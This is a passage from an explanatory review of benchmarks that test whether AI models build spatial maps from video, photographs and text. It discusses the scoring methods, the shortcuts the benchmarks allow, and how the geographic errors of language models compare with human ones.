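- For routes, it has to work out which way the camera faces at the end, given its direction at the start. It also has to choose the written directions that match the walk, and recognise whether the walk has returned to an earlier place, and when it was there before.
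- For survey knowledge, it has to choose the map on which a line shows the correct route, and estimate the straight-line distance between the start and the end. This last question is like working out how far the bookshop is from the bakery after walking past home.

Eighteen people answered 71% of a sample of the questions correctly. GPT-5 scored 45%, Gemini 2.5 Flash about 38% and Claude Opus 35%, while two smaller models did no better than chance. These models are older than the two commercial ones Frey tested, so the scores are a poor guide to what models could do by late 2026.

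The comparison with people is also uneven. People watched the full video, but each model received 32 still frames. In a ten-minute clip, that is one frame every 19 seconds, or about every 30 metres of walking. The walker could turn a corner between two frames, and no frame would show the turn. When Mahendran and colleagues gave GPT-5 more frames, its score rose to 57%, which closed almost half of the gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly improved even with 600 frames.

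### Reading street signs

Mahendran and colleagues argue that models match street signs in the video with names on the map and don't keep track of the path at all. They tested this by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash maps with and without street names, sometimes adding written directions for the correct route.

| What Gemini 2.5 Flash received | Chose the right map, with street names | Chose the right map, without street names |
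|---|---|---|
| Video | 28.6% | 18.4% |
| Video and written directions | 34.7% | 26.5% |
| Written directions, no video | 46.3% | 38.1% |

With only the video, Gemini did no better than chance once the names were gone, which supports the view that it had been reading signs. In an easier version, where the five routes didn't overlap, it did better on maps with names but still struggled on maps without them. Giving it the camera's position and direction did not help much, so its inability to sense the walker's movements was not its only difficulty.

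Mahendran and colleagues write that the written directions helped only on maps with street names, but the last row of the table shows that scores also rose on maps without them. Gemini couldn't use street names on those maps, so it must have matched some of the turns or compass directions to the shape of a line. It had some ability to relate a route to a map, but it was much worse at getting the route out of the video. Adding the video to the directions lowered its score. The researchers ran this test only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, although GPT-5 was the stronger model.

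The models' written explanations also suggest that they relied on recognition. When asked how far away a building was, Gemini found the right moment in the video but then used an incorrect address from memory. Claude Opus recognised the same building and estimated 140 metres when the true distance was 178. Such explanations are only weak evidence, because a model can write a plausible account that does not match how it reached its answer.

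Two models did better than people at noticing that a walk had returned to an earlier place, which people often missed. By their own account, the models compared individual frames, and Gemini once mistook one statue for another. Mahendran and colleagues see this as a way to avoid building a map. But recognising a familiar spot is also a sensible way for a person to notice a loop, and people in the wormhole maze seem to have corrected their sense of position this way. Correctly judging whether a walk has returned to an earlier place is therefore poor evidence that a person or machine has built a map.

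### How a shortcut can pass for a map

*TOPVIEWRS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an older test, allows an even simpler shortcut because it shows the model the whole layout, which the model only has to read. Its 11,384 questions are about views of houses from above. Some views look like photographs, while others replace each object with a coloured box. On the photographic views, Google's Gemini identified objects and rooms 90% of the time, but it correctly answered only 32% of the questions about room counts and the relations between things, where chance was 25%. On a sample of 60 questions, four people averaged 90% and GPT-4V averaged 42%.

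GPT-4V scored 77% on counting rooms with the photographic views, but the correct answer was one or two in 95% of cases, so a model that knew nothing about the house could do well by choosing a small number. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4V to locate things before answering, its counting score fell to 26%, while its score for spatial relations rose from 20% to 27%. This suggests it had been guessing plausible numbers instead of counting. The evidence is mixed, though, because the same instruction improved its counting on the views with coloured boxes.

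Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2025), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, made such shortcuts harder to use. In their test, SPACE, a model is shown a walk through a simulated environment and then answers questions about directions, distances and the correct map. People chose the right one of four maps 97% of the time, while GPT-4o did so 33% of the time, not far above the 25% expected by chance.

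In another SPACE task, which isn't multiple choice, the model watches a roundabout walk to a goal and then has to find a shorter way there, one step at a time, much as Tolman's rats did. A perfect route scores 100 and random steps score 0. GPT-4o scored 6 with a ground-level view of the environment and 26 with a view of its immediate surroundings from above. SPACE and the test by Li and colleagues cover models from 2024 or earlier, so they are now useful mainly for their methods.

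With multiple-choice questions, a model doesn't have to be good at drawing or giving coordinates, people can answer the same questions, and the chance level is known. But a right answer shows only that the model could tell the right option from the others. Suppose a tester asks which way the bookshop is from the bakery. Someone who knows only that the bookshop is in the east of town can answer correctly if the options are south-east, north, west and north-west, but has to guess if they are south-east, east, north-east and south. Gemini's rise from 39% to 85% in Frey's test shows how much the choice of wrong options can matter.

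Testers can rule out some shortcuts. When Mahendran and colleagues replaced the video with blank frames, Gemini's accuracy fell to chance, so its earlier answers had not come from the wording of the questions alone. Frey checked that no model gained an advantage by favouring one position in the list of options. Neither check would reveal shortcuts in the pictures, such as street signs. To find those, a tester has to remove one cue at a time, as Mahendran and colleagues did with the street names.

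Even a model that passes every check may not have an allocentric map. In Frey's test, the first picture is still available when the model answers, so the model could in principle rotate that view until it matches an option, without representing the landscape independently of the observer. Separate questions also don't show whether a model's knowledge is consistent. In the wormhole maze, checking consistency required comparing opposite shortcuts.

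The format is therefore best suited to measuring whether a machine is as accurate as people. It can also test whether a machine makes human errors, if the tester includes those errors among the options. For the distance from the bakery to the bookshop, the options could be the correct 500 metres and the woman's mistaken 450. To find out how a machine organises its knowledge, a tester has to ask many questions about the same place and check whether any single map could produce all the answers.

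## Tests that make a model write or draw its map

A tester can also ask a model to map a whole place by writing down coordinates or drawing a plan, then compare this reported map with the true layout. A reported map of the woman's town covers all six distances and directions between her home, the bakery, the bookshop and the park, so it contains far more information than one multiple-choice answer and is harder to get right by guessing. But testers can score a map in many ways, and a reported map may not match what the model represents internally.

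### Objects on a grid

*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a test with more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of homes, offices, laboratories and factories. Questions include how far the keyboard is from the television and how to get from one object to another. On a sample of 400 questions, people scored 79% and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, about 46%. People were almost always right about how things were arranged and in what order they appeared. Their lead over the models was much smaller when the task was to estimate sizes and distances.

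Yang and colleagues compare the error in each numerical answer with ten tolerances, from 50% down to 5%, and the score is the share of tolerances that the error is smaller than. If the true distance is 500 metres, an answer of 450 is off by 10%, which is smaller than eight of the ten. The woman's mistaken estimate of the distance between the two shops would therefore earn 80%, so the score is poor at detecting distortions of that size.

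They also had models place the objects from a video on a 10 by 10 grid, as if seen from above. The models tended to place neighbouring objects correctly relative to each other but got the overall layout wrong. This resembles Tversky's collage of separate pieces, but small errors that add up over longer distances can produce the same pattern in a single map. Writing the map before answering improved the models' judgements of distance. Asking them to reason step by step, which helps with many other problems, did not raise their average score.

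*Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents MindCube, a test that shows a model a few photographs of a scene from different sides and asks about things hidden in the current view. Some models also had to write a map on a 10 by 10 grid. A program scores the map by classifying the second object in each pair as right of, left of, above or below the first, based on whether the horizontal or vertical gap is larger. On a map of the woman's town with north at the top, the bookshop is to the right of the bakery because it is 400 metres further east and only 300 metres further south. The program tries the map in several rotations and keeps the best match. A map passes the strictest test if every pair has the correct relation.

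### Training a model to map first

Wang and colleagues trained a small, 3-billion-parameter model to write a map, reason about it and then answer. They compared this with other kinds of training by testing the models on 1,050 questions, on which guessing would score about 33%. They also trained some versions with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward.

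| Training | Correct answers | Maps with every relation right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | No map |
| Questions and answers only | 52.7% | No map |
| Reasoning, then answer | 55.4% | No map |
| Map, then answer | 54.3% | 45.5% |
| Map, reasoning, then answer | 57.8% | 35.3% |
| Reasoning, then answer, with reinforcement learning | 59.1% | No map |
| Map, reasoning, then answer, with reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 35.3% |

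The best version gained 23.5 points over the untrained model, but most of the gain did not come from maps. Training on questions and answers alone added 15 points. Writing a map added only about 2 points over reasoning alone, with or without reinforcement learning. The model that drew the most accurate maps answered fewer questions correctly than the one that reasoned about less accurate maps, so training a model to draw a map does not necessarily teach it to use the map.

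A second set of runs makes the 2-point difference look less certain. The training maps in the main runs listed objects in random order, so Wang and colleagues repeated the training with a consistent order, such as clockwise from the camera. This change should not have affected the version that only reasoned, because it wrote no maps, yet its score fell from 55.4% to 53.5%. Differences of about 2 points can therefore arise between runs. But the version that mapped and reasoned did best in both sets, leading by 7 points in the second.

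The consistent order also raised the share of maps with every relation right from 46% to 89% among models trained to write a map and answer directly. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to a predictable pattern that the model could exploit without understanding the scene, so they treat the random order as the fairer test. The conference version of their study, published in 2026 as *MindCube*, reports the same main results.

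Later methods give maps a larger role during reasoning. *Active Exploring like a Pigeon* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to keep updating a top-down map as it reasons. The method also translates statements such as "object 1 is to the left of object 0" into short pieces of code, so a program can check each step, not just the final answer.

### A map at every step

In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) let models choose where to look. A model explores three connected rooms, each with four objects. It can turn, walk to an object it can see, or look at the 90 degrees in front of it, and it chooses when to stop, with a limit of 20 steps. Looking returns a picture in one version of the test and text in the other, for example that a chair is near and to the front left.

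After each step, the testers ask the model for a map of everything it has seen so far, with coordinates measured from the starting point and the direction each object faces. They also ask for a small map of what is currently in view. When the exploration is over, the model answers nine kinds of questions about the rooms. Zhang and colleagues score the positions on a map as follows:

position score = (K/N) · exp(−RMSE / L)

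K is the number of objects on the reported map and N is the number in the scene. RMSE is the root mean square error, found by squaring the distance between each object's reported and true positions, averaging the squares and taking the square root. L is the root mean square of the objects' true distances from the starting point, so that the same error counts for less in a larger scene.

Suppose a model starts in the middle of the woman's town, 250 metres from each of the four places, so L is 250. If its map leaves out the park and puts the other three places 50 metres from their true positions, the score is 3/4 × exp(−50/250), or about 61%. If the map also included the park, 50 metres from its true position, the score would be 82%.

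The next table shows three scores for each of four wrong maps of the town. The last score comes from bidimensional regression, which ignores a map's position, size and orientation.

| Reported map | Pairs correct, as Wang and colleagues score them | Position score of Zhang and colleagues | r² from bidimensional regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A square with sides of 350 metres | 4 of 6 | 87% | 0.98 |
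| A rectangle twice as long from east to west | 6 of 6 | 45% | 0.92 |
| The correct map turned by 90 degrees | 6 of 6 | 24% | 1 |
| All four places at the starting point | 0 of 6 | 37% | Undefined |

The square is nearly right, but it loses credit for two pairs because their horizontal and vertical gaps are now equal. Doubling the town's length is a much larger error, yet it doesn't lower the pairwise score. The position score penalises the rotated map heavily, which is reasonable in this test because the model's starting direction is available to it. But a map that puts everything at the starting point scores 37% whatever the layout, because its RMSE equals L. With images, GPT-5.2's final maps averaged 42% for position and Gemini 3 Pro's averaged 63%. GPT-5.2 therefore scored only slightly higher than a map with no information about where anything is, though its score also fell whenever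 it left an object out.

### People do better with pictures, models with text

The next table gives the average score over all nine kinds of questions and the score for listing every object's coordinates, the question closest to drawing a map.

| | Images, all questions | Text, all questions | Images, coordinates | Text, coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.4% | 86.7% | 93.4% | 66.6% |
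| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 81.5% | 63.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 72.0% | 43.4% | 77.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.6% | 65.9% | 37.4% | 68.8% |

People scored far higher than the models when the scenes were presented as images. With text, all three models listed coordinates more accurately than people did, but people still had the highest average across all the questions. The human scores come from only three people, who explored five scenes in each version. Their average rose to 99% in both versions when they could use instruments such as protractors and compasses. Whether a model matches human accuracy therefore depends on how both receive the information and which tools the people can use.

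Poor exploration explains part of the models' difficulty. A simple program that looked in every direction before moving to the next room needed about nine steps to see everything, and people needed about ten. With images, Gemini 3 Pro took about 14 steps and GPT-5.2 about 17. GPT-5.2 tended to go through a new door before it had finished looking around the room. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models a record of a program's exploration instead of having them explore, GPT-5.2's score rose from 72% to 90% with text, but only from 46% to 57% with images. Gemini 3 Pro gained 5 points with text and 3 with images. Even with this record, both models remained far behind people when working from images.

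### Entries that get worse, and objects that move

The models reported a map at every step, so Zhang and colleagues could check whether each object a model had already seen was placed at least as accurately as one step earlier. GPT-5.2 passed 56% of these checks with images, and Gemini 3 Pro passed 62%. Both passed about 68% with text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models often replace correct map entries with wrong ones.

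However, the check counts a tiny slip the same as a move to another room. A model that wrote a fresh map at each step, with new errors of the same typical size, would fail about half the checks even if it forgot nothing. With images, GPT-5.2 scored 72% for the positions of objects it had just seen, but 42% on its final map. Some of this drop may be forgetting, but the final map is also harder to write because the model has to combine views from different places and measure everything from the starting point.

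In another experiment, the testers secretly moved or turned four objects after the first exploration and sent the models back to find the changes. With text, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both found nearly all of them. With images, GPT-5.2 scored 68% at identifying moved objects but 14% at identifying turned ones, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83% and 24%. Afterwards, GPT-5.2 still gave the old direction for 69% of the turned objects, and Gemini 3 Pro for 51%.

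Zhang and colleagues call this "belief inertia", meaning that old entries persist despite new evidence. For the turned objects, poor vision is another possible explanation, because the models could barely tell which way objects faced. A model that habitually writes "north" when it is unsure would also repeat its old answer. The moved objects provide better evidence of inertia, because the remaining errors in their positions tended to point back towards the old location. This tendency was stronger with images than with text.

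### Writing a map and being given one

Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro the true map before asking the questions. Accuracy rose to about 95% with both images and text, so the models' main difficulty was working out the layout.

However, the models did slightly worse when they had to write their own map before answering than when they answered directly. Zhang and colleagues infer that a model's internal representation is richer or more accurate than the map it writes. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the model can still use the record of its exploration when it answers. To say where the lamp is relative to the chair, it can use a point in the record where both were visible, without working out where anything else is. Direct answers could then be more accurate than the written map even if the model has no better internal map.

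In MindCube, writing a map helped mainly after training. Without training, the small model answered 40.5% of the questions correctly when it reasoned and 41.3% when it wrote a map first, a difference of nine questions out of 1,050. Fewer than 10% of its maps had every relation right. The true map didn't help it much either. When the model answered directly, having the true map lowered its accuracy from 37.8% to 32.0%, about the level of guessing. When it had the true map and also reasoned, its accuracy reached 41.4%.

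The two sets of results probably differ because they come from different models and different kinds of map. The small model was bad at both making and using maps, and training improved both skills. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro already reason before they answer, so writing a map adds less, and any mistake in it can carry over into the answer. They also have more chances to make mistakes, because they must give coordinates and facing directions for 12 objects, while MindCube needs only rough relations between a few. Training a strong model to write maps of the rooms in *Theory of Space* would test this explanation.

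Another approach is to give a model a map made by other software. In *World2Mind*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that estimates depth from a video or a set of photographs, identifies the objects and describes their positions as seen from above. The model can use the tool when it classifies a question as spatial.

| | VSI-Bench sample, alone | VSI-Bench sample, with the tool | MindCube sample, alone | MindCube sample, with the tool |
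|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 61% | 75% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38% | 56% | 49% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 54% | 50% | 55% |

People scored 79% on the VSI-Bench sample and 95% on the MindCube sample. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks, says the best models score far below people on MindCube. The gap seems to have narrowed, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% without the tool, while the best model in the original study scored 48% on the full test.

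The gains support the view that these models can use a layout better than they can work one out from pictures. Ruan and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 the tool's written map without any pictures, and on some kinds of questions the models came close to their scores with pictures. But the map can't account for all of the improvement. GPT-5.2 gained most, 29 points, on questions about the order in which objects appeared in the video, and the positions of objects don't show that order. The tool also detects objects, can trace the camera's path and comes with instructions to compare different kinds of evidence, any of which might have helped. On some questions, the tool lowered scores. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 58% on the sizes of objects, possibly because it relied on a faulty reconstruction instead of the pictures.

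*Thinking on Maps* had AI agents explore simplified street maps of 15 cities and varied the form in which they stored what they found. Storing the information as a sequence or a graph made them much better at planning routes, while how they explored had little effect on their later answers. Planning a route depends mainly on which streets connect, so a model may not need full coordinates to do it.

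### Floor plans from photographs

*Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025) asks models to draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs, instead of listing coordinates. It covers 50 apartments. Language models write code that a program turns into a floor plan, while image generators draw the plan directly. Walls must be black, doors must be green, and each room must have a red dot in the middle so that a program can find the room.

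The program numbers the rooms from largest to smallest and compares the drawn plan with the true one. The score is a weighted average of six parts:

- which rooms share a door (50%)
- how many connections each room has (20%)
- what share of all possible connections exist (10%)
- the number of rooms (10%)
- the number of doors (5%)
- how many doors are in horizontal and in vertical walls (5%)

Petersson and colleagues acknowledge several flaws in their scoring. The score ignores the shapes of rooms, so a long, narrow kitchen counts the same as a square one. A model can also score badly because it broke the drawing rules, even if it understood the apartment. One image generator, NanoBanana, broke these rules by repeatedly adding furniture. Because the program identifies rooms only by their size, a small mistake in size can make correct doors count as wrong.

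Suppose a hall has doors to a living room, a bedroom and a kitchen, and is the smallest of the four. Rooms are numbered from largest to smallest, so the living room is 1, the bedroom 2, the kitchen 3 and the hall 4, and the doors connect 1–4, 2–4 and 3–4. If someone draws every door correctly but makes the hall slightly larger than the kitchen, the hall becomes room 3 and the kitchen room 4, and the doors connect 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4. Together the two plans contain five different connections, of which they share only one, so the largest part of the score falls from 1 to 0.2, which alone lowers the total by 40 points out of 100.

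The human participant made this kind of mistake in Petersson and colleagues' comparison on 12 apartments. All the participant's plans had the right connections, but some had the wrong size order. The participant still scored well above every model. One person's drawings are weak evidence of how people remember apartments, but they suggest that the score penalises a human strength, since a plan with the right doors and the wrong sizes is still a good cognitive graph.

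In 2025, most models did no better than a baseline of typical floor plans that models drew without seeing any photographs. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 beat the baseline but did far worse than the human. Agents that could look at the photographs repeatedly and revise their drawings did not do much better. One agent never looked at its plans before submitting them.

A second version of the test is open only to agents, which can keep notes from one apartment to the next. Its leaderboard sets the random baseline at 0 and a perfect plan at 1, according to Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2*. The highest score on an unofficial tracker, LLM Reference's *Blueprint-Bench 2*, is 38.6% for Claude Fable 5, from a table that Anthropic published with the model in June 2026. The next best model scored 36.2%. If these figures use the leaderboard's scale, Claude Fable 5 got a little over a third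 of the way from the baseline to a perfect plan. They are not directly comparable with the 2025 results, which used a different scale and setting, and newer models may have done better.

### Searching a building during an alarm

In *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide*, La Malfa, Alon and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can make a map and then act on it. Their test, EMRD, has a model steer a robot through a simulated building during an evacuation alarm, record the objects it finds and choose the safest room for people to gather in. The November 2026 version of the study covers 11 models and 16 homes, offices, clinics and schools.

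All but one of the models did the task in two ways. In one, a program stored the map and showed it to the model at every step. In the other, the model received only its past images and answers, and had to write out the whole map every ten steps and at the end. The table gives the share of objects seen that appeared in the right room on the final map, then the share of the map's entries that were correct.

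| | Program stores the map | Model relies on its own history |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 90%, 90% | 88%, 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77%, 70% | 43%, 92% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 64%, 68% | 59%, 85% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65%, 61% | 49%, 75% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 59%, 69% | 28%, 74% |

Gemini 4 Argon saw about 80% of the objects in each building and recorded nearly all of those, so its maps covered a little over 70% of the objects. It lost little when no program stored the map and it had to rely on its own history. The eight open-weight models saw fewer than half of the objects on average when a program stored the map. Without the stored map, their final maps had about half as many entries.

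This design separates forgetting an object from failing to record it. Of the 27 points that the downloadable models lost without the stored map, 15 came from objects they never recorded correctly and 12 from objects that they had recorded earlier but that were missing from the final map. The models kept fewer of their entries in larger buildings. This is clearer evidence of forgetting than the position checks in *Theory of Space*, because an object that disappears from the map or ends up in the wrong room is more than a small error.

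The task is easier in one respect, however, because the robot receives its own coordinates at every step and the model does not have to track the robot's position. An entry also counts as correct if the object is in the right room, even if its coordinates are inaccurate. A score of 90% therefore shows that the model places most objects in the right room, but it does not require accurate survey knowledge.

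La Malfa and colleagues then tested whether the models' final decisions depended on what they had recorded. They swapped the name of the room each model had chosen with the name of a different type of room, such as a kitchen with a bedroom, and asked the model to choose again. The objects, doors and picture stayed the same. The downloadable models switched to the room that now had the original name in 33% of cases, compared with 9% when nothing had changed. The three commercial models did so in 22% of cases, compared with 5%. The effect was statistically significant for seven of the 11 models, and Gemini 4 Argon was the only one that showed no effect.

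The record already listed the objects in each room, so the models did not need to infer them from the room's name, although a name can be sensible evidence because kitchens often contain stoves and knives. When La Malfa and colleagues removed all the names, the models usually kept their original choice, so the objects influenced their decisions. But for many models, the name could outweigh the objects when the two disagreed, so an accurate map does not guarantee that a model will act on it.

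The study probably underestimates what some models can do. To save money, the researchers turned off reasoning for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and set it to low for Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini's lead over the other two is hard to interpret because they could not reason before answering. No people took the test, so it is unknown whether a person would record more or less than 90% of the objects.

### How much a reported map reveals

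*Theory of Space* treats the maps that models report as an imperfect but useful sign of what they represent. The Stanford AI Lab's summary of the study goes further and presents the maps as a way to test whether a model really understands a space. The study's main evidence is that models with better maps of a scene also answered more questions about it correctly. The correlation with images was 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.65 for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 0.42 and 0.47 with text.

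These correlations are high enough for a bad map to be a useful warning that a model will answer badly, but they do not show that the model uses the map, or anything like it, to answer. If a model never enters one of the rooms, both its map and its answers will suffer, even if it produces them in completely different ways. Comparing individual mistakes would be more informative. If a model's map wrongly puts the bookshop north of the bakery, and the model also tells people to go north from the bakery to reach the bookshop, the two mistakes probably have a common source. If it correctly sends them south-east, the map is a poor guide to what the model knows.

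A reported map can also make a model's knowledge look more consistent than it is, as people's drawings of the wormhole maze did. A language model could write a consistent list of coordinates and still give incompatible answers about opposite directions. The map alone can't show whether the model relies on one coordinate system or something closer to a labelled graph.

A model may represent a layout correctly but write or draw it badly, so researchers also look for spatial information in its internal activity. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* finds some spatial information in language models, but it is fragile and differs from task to task, so there may be no single internal map for the written or drawn one to match.

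Unlike multiple-choice answers, reported maps show the direction of each error, so a tester could check whether a model straightens crooked streets or lines up neighbouring places, as people do. Most scores in these studies discard that information because they measure only how closely a map matches the true layout. An exception is the belief-inertia score of Zhang and colleagues, which depends on whether the remaining errors point back towards an object's old position.

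## Whether machines make the errors people make

Reno lies north-west of San Diego, but most people place it to the north-east because they judge the cities' positions by those of their states. A language model that also answers "north-east" is human-aligned in the strictest sense, because it makes the same error.

### Directions between cities

Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 for this error. These models are now several generations old. They were asked 14 questions about whether one city was north-east, north-west, south-east or south-west of another. Most of the cities were in the United States. In seven questions, judging by the positions of the cities' states, countries or continents would give the wrong answer. Each model was asked every question ten times, afresh each time.

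On the seven ordinary questions, the models were right 86% to 89% of the time. On the seven trap questions, GPT-4 scored 33%, GPT-3.5 16% and Llama 2 7%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the two weaker models were biased towards wrong answers. Over all 14 questions, the published scores for each question give 59% for GPT-4, 51% for GPT-3.5 and 48% for Llama 2. The article reports 55%, 47% and 45%, apparently because it divides by 150 answers instead of 140.

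The table shows how many of the ten answers to each trap question were correct.

| Direction asked for | Correct answer | Usual wrong answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilmington, Delaware, to Philadelphia | North-east | North-west | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| San Diego to Reno | North-west | North-east | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Memphis to Milwaukee | North-east | North-west | 0 | 10 | 0 |
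| Tijuana to San Antonio | South-east | North-east | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Portland, Oregon, to Toronto | South-east | North-east | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monaco to Chicago | South-west | North-west | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rome to Philadelphia | South-west | North-west | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models' answers to the last three questions may not be mistakes. Fulman and colleagues decided the correct answers by comparing latitudes and longitudes, as on a flat map. On a round Earth, the shortest route from Rome to Philadelphia begins towards the north-west, although Philadelphia is slightly further south than Rome. The shortest routes from Monaco to Chicago and from Portland to Toronto also begin in the direction the models gave. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026), a test of how language models handle coordinates, has a task in which the correct answer is the direction in which the shortest route begins. In one example,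 the correct direction from Vancouver to a town in Nigeria is north-east, though Nigeria is far to the south.

Nothing suggests that the models were working out shortest routes, but those three questions can't count as clear evidence that they make the error people make. On the other four, GPT-4 was right 23 times out of 40, GPT-3.5 11 times and Llama 2 five times. These scores are well below those for the ordinary questions, so the effect does not depend on the three doubtful questions. But it rests on very few questions, and asking each one ten times shows only how consistently a model answers it.

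GPT-4 also made a mistake that people would probably not make. It always put Quito south-east of New York, but Quito is slightly west of New York. People tend to imagine South America too far west, which would have led them to the right answer. Fulman and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so they could not check this or measure how closely the models' errors matched human ones.

### Repeating the questions on a newer model

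*Evidence for Systematic Bias in the Spatial Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), by the same researchers, tests other kinds of error with 22 questions. GPT-4 always answered that Pittsburgh is closer to Philadelphia than New Haven is. Pittsburgh is about 450 km away and New Haven about 250 km, but Pittsburgh is in the same state as Philadelphia. People similarly judge places in the same group to be closer together than places in different groups. The researchers say their study is too small for statistical conclusions and they may be unable to tell where such errors come from.

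Truong and colleagues put the 22 questions to GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. It correctly answered seven of the ten questions about regions and two of the four about lining up Europe with North America. GPT-4 had scored 75% and 50% on the same questions, so the newer model did no better. When the questions included each city's coordinates, GPT-4.1 got all 14 right, showing that it could compare positions when given them. GPT-4 had sometimes printed the correct coordinates of Portland and Toronto and still given the wrong direction.

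GPT-4.1 scored zero on the remaining eight questions, with and without coordinates. Truong and colleagues attribute this to deeper limits in spatial reasoning, but a scoring fault seems more likely. They describe the whole set as questions about compass directions, although these eight ask for the name of a city, so a program looking for a direction would have marked every answer wrong. Half of the eight were easy, and GPT-4 had answered three of those four correctly every time. Some asked only which of two cities was further west, which a model with the coordinates can answer by comparing longitudes.

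GPT-4.1 also made the region error found in GPT-4, but it is an old model by the standards of late 2026, so its results don't establish whether current models make the error.

### City positions from word statistics

A model could pick up the region error without seeing a map. Fulman and colleagues point out that people simplify geography and write down their misconceptions. Writers often describe the United States as south of Canada, for example, though parts of it are further north than parts of Canada.

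Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, tested how much geography ordinary text contains. They used fastText, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, based on the words that appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. For each city, they calculated:

linguistic latitude = cos(city, North) − cos(city, South)

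Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is higher when the words are used more similarly. If a city's name had a cosine of 0.30 with "North" and 0.20 with "South", its linguistic latitude would be 0.10. A positive value corresponds to a position in the north. Linguistic longitude works the same way with "East" and "West". For 25 European capitals in eight languages, real latitude accounted for about 24% of the variation in linguistic latitude, and real longitude for about 10% of the variation in linguistic longitude. The text contained a recognisable but very rough map.

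Gatti and colleagues then asked 43 Italian students which of two Italian cities was further north. The students were faster and more accurate when the cities were further apart in latitude, whether the researchers measured the gap on the ground or in the text. The gap in the text better predicted their speed, and the real gap their accuracy. In another experiment, 41 students saw a dot on a map of Italy and chose which of two cities it marked. The pattern was the same, though the text was only slightly better at predicting speed.

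Gatti and colleagues conclude that language accounts for specific distortions in people's judgements of where cities are. But they analysed response times only for correct answers, so these "distortions" are differences in how long people took to answer correctly. They also used only the size of the gap between cities in the text, not which city was further north, so the experiments did not test whether people reverse the pairs of cities that are reversed in the text. Real geography predicted the students' mistakes better than the text did.

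The link between text and speed has at least two explanations. Gatti and colleagues think that people's mental maps draw partly on language, so an Italian who constantly hears Milan mentioned together with the north can place it quickly without picturing a map. Alternatively, people may learn where cities are from maps and journeys, and the text may match their judgements because they write what they already believe. Karimi, Janowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Geo-Alignment of Vague Cognitive Regions*, are similarly cautious about language models. They treat where a model places the edge of Northern California as a trace of its training text, not as a substitute for asking people.

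Both explanations could be true, since people learn from text that other people wrote. An experiment could separate them by teaching people an invented country from a map while varying the stories they read about it. If two groups studied the same map but each misplaced cities in the direction its own stories suggested, language must have influenced what they remembered or how they answered. Neither explanation explains much of everyday navigation. Hardly anyone has written about the street between the woman's park and bookshop, so word statistics can't explain why she underestimates its length by 100 metres. Gatti and colleagues also accept that sensory experience is essential for places that language does not describe.

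### How to compare errors

To find out whether a model makes the same errors as people, a tester has to give the model and people the same questions and account for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated.

*Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced a measure of this kind for comparing people with image-recognition networks, called error consistency. It uses Cohen's kappa, the statistic that Frey used in 4MT-VLM. *LAION-C* (2025), a later test of image recognition, gives the formula as:

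κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong, and pₑ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

Suppose the woman and a model answer the same 100 questions about her town. She gets 70 right and the model gets 60 right.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Woman right | 50 | 20 |
| Woman wrong | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 70 questions, so pₒ is 0.70. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the questions and both wrong on 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%, so pₑ is 0.54. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. Most of the 70% raw agreement comes from both being right fairly often.

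Whether 0.35 is high depends on how well people agree with one another. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compares how people and vision models group the parts of an image. It calculated kappa for every pair among ten people and found an average of 0.49, with a range from 0.15 to 0.81. If answers about the town varied as much, a model with a kappa of 0.35 would resemble the woman more than some of her neighbours do. *LAION-C* found kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between image-recognition models and people.

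Kappa doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy, which is why Frey's models could not score high against a much more accurate person. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that kappa is 0 if only one side makes mistakes and undefined if neither does. The measure will therefore become less useful as models approach perfect scores. It is also imprecise in small tests. Even with 100 questions, the woman's kappa of 0.35 could easily be 0.15 or 0.55 in a larger sample, and with 14 questions it would mean very little.

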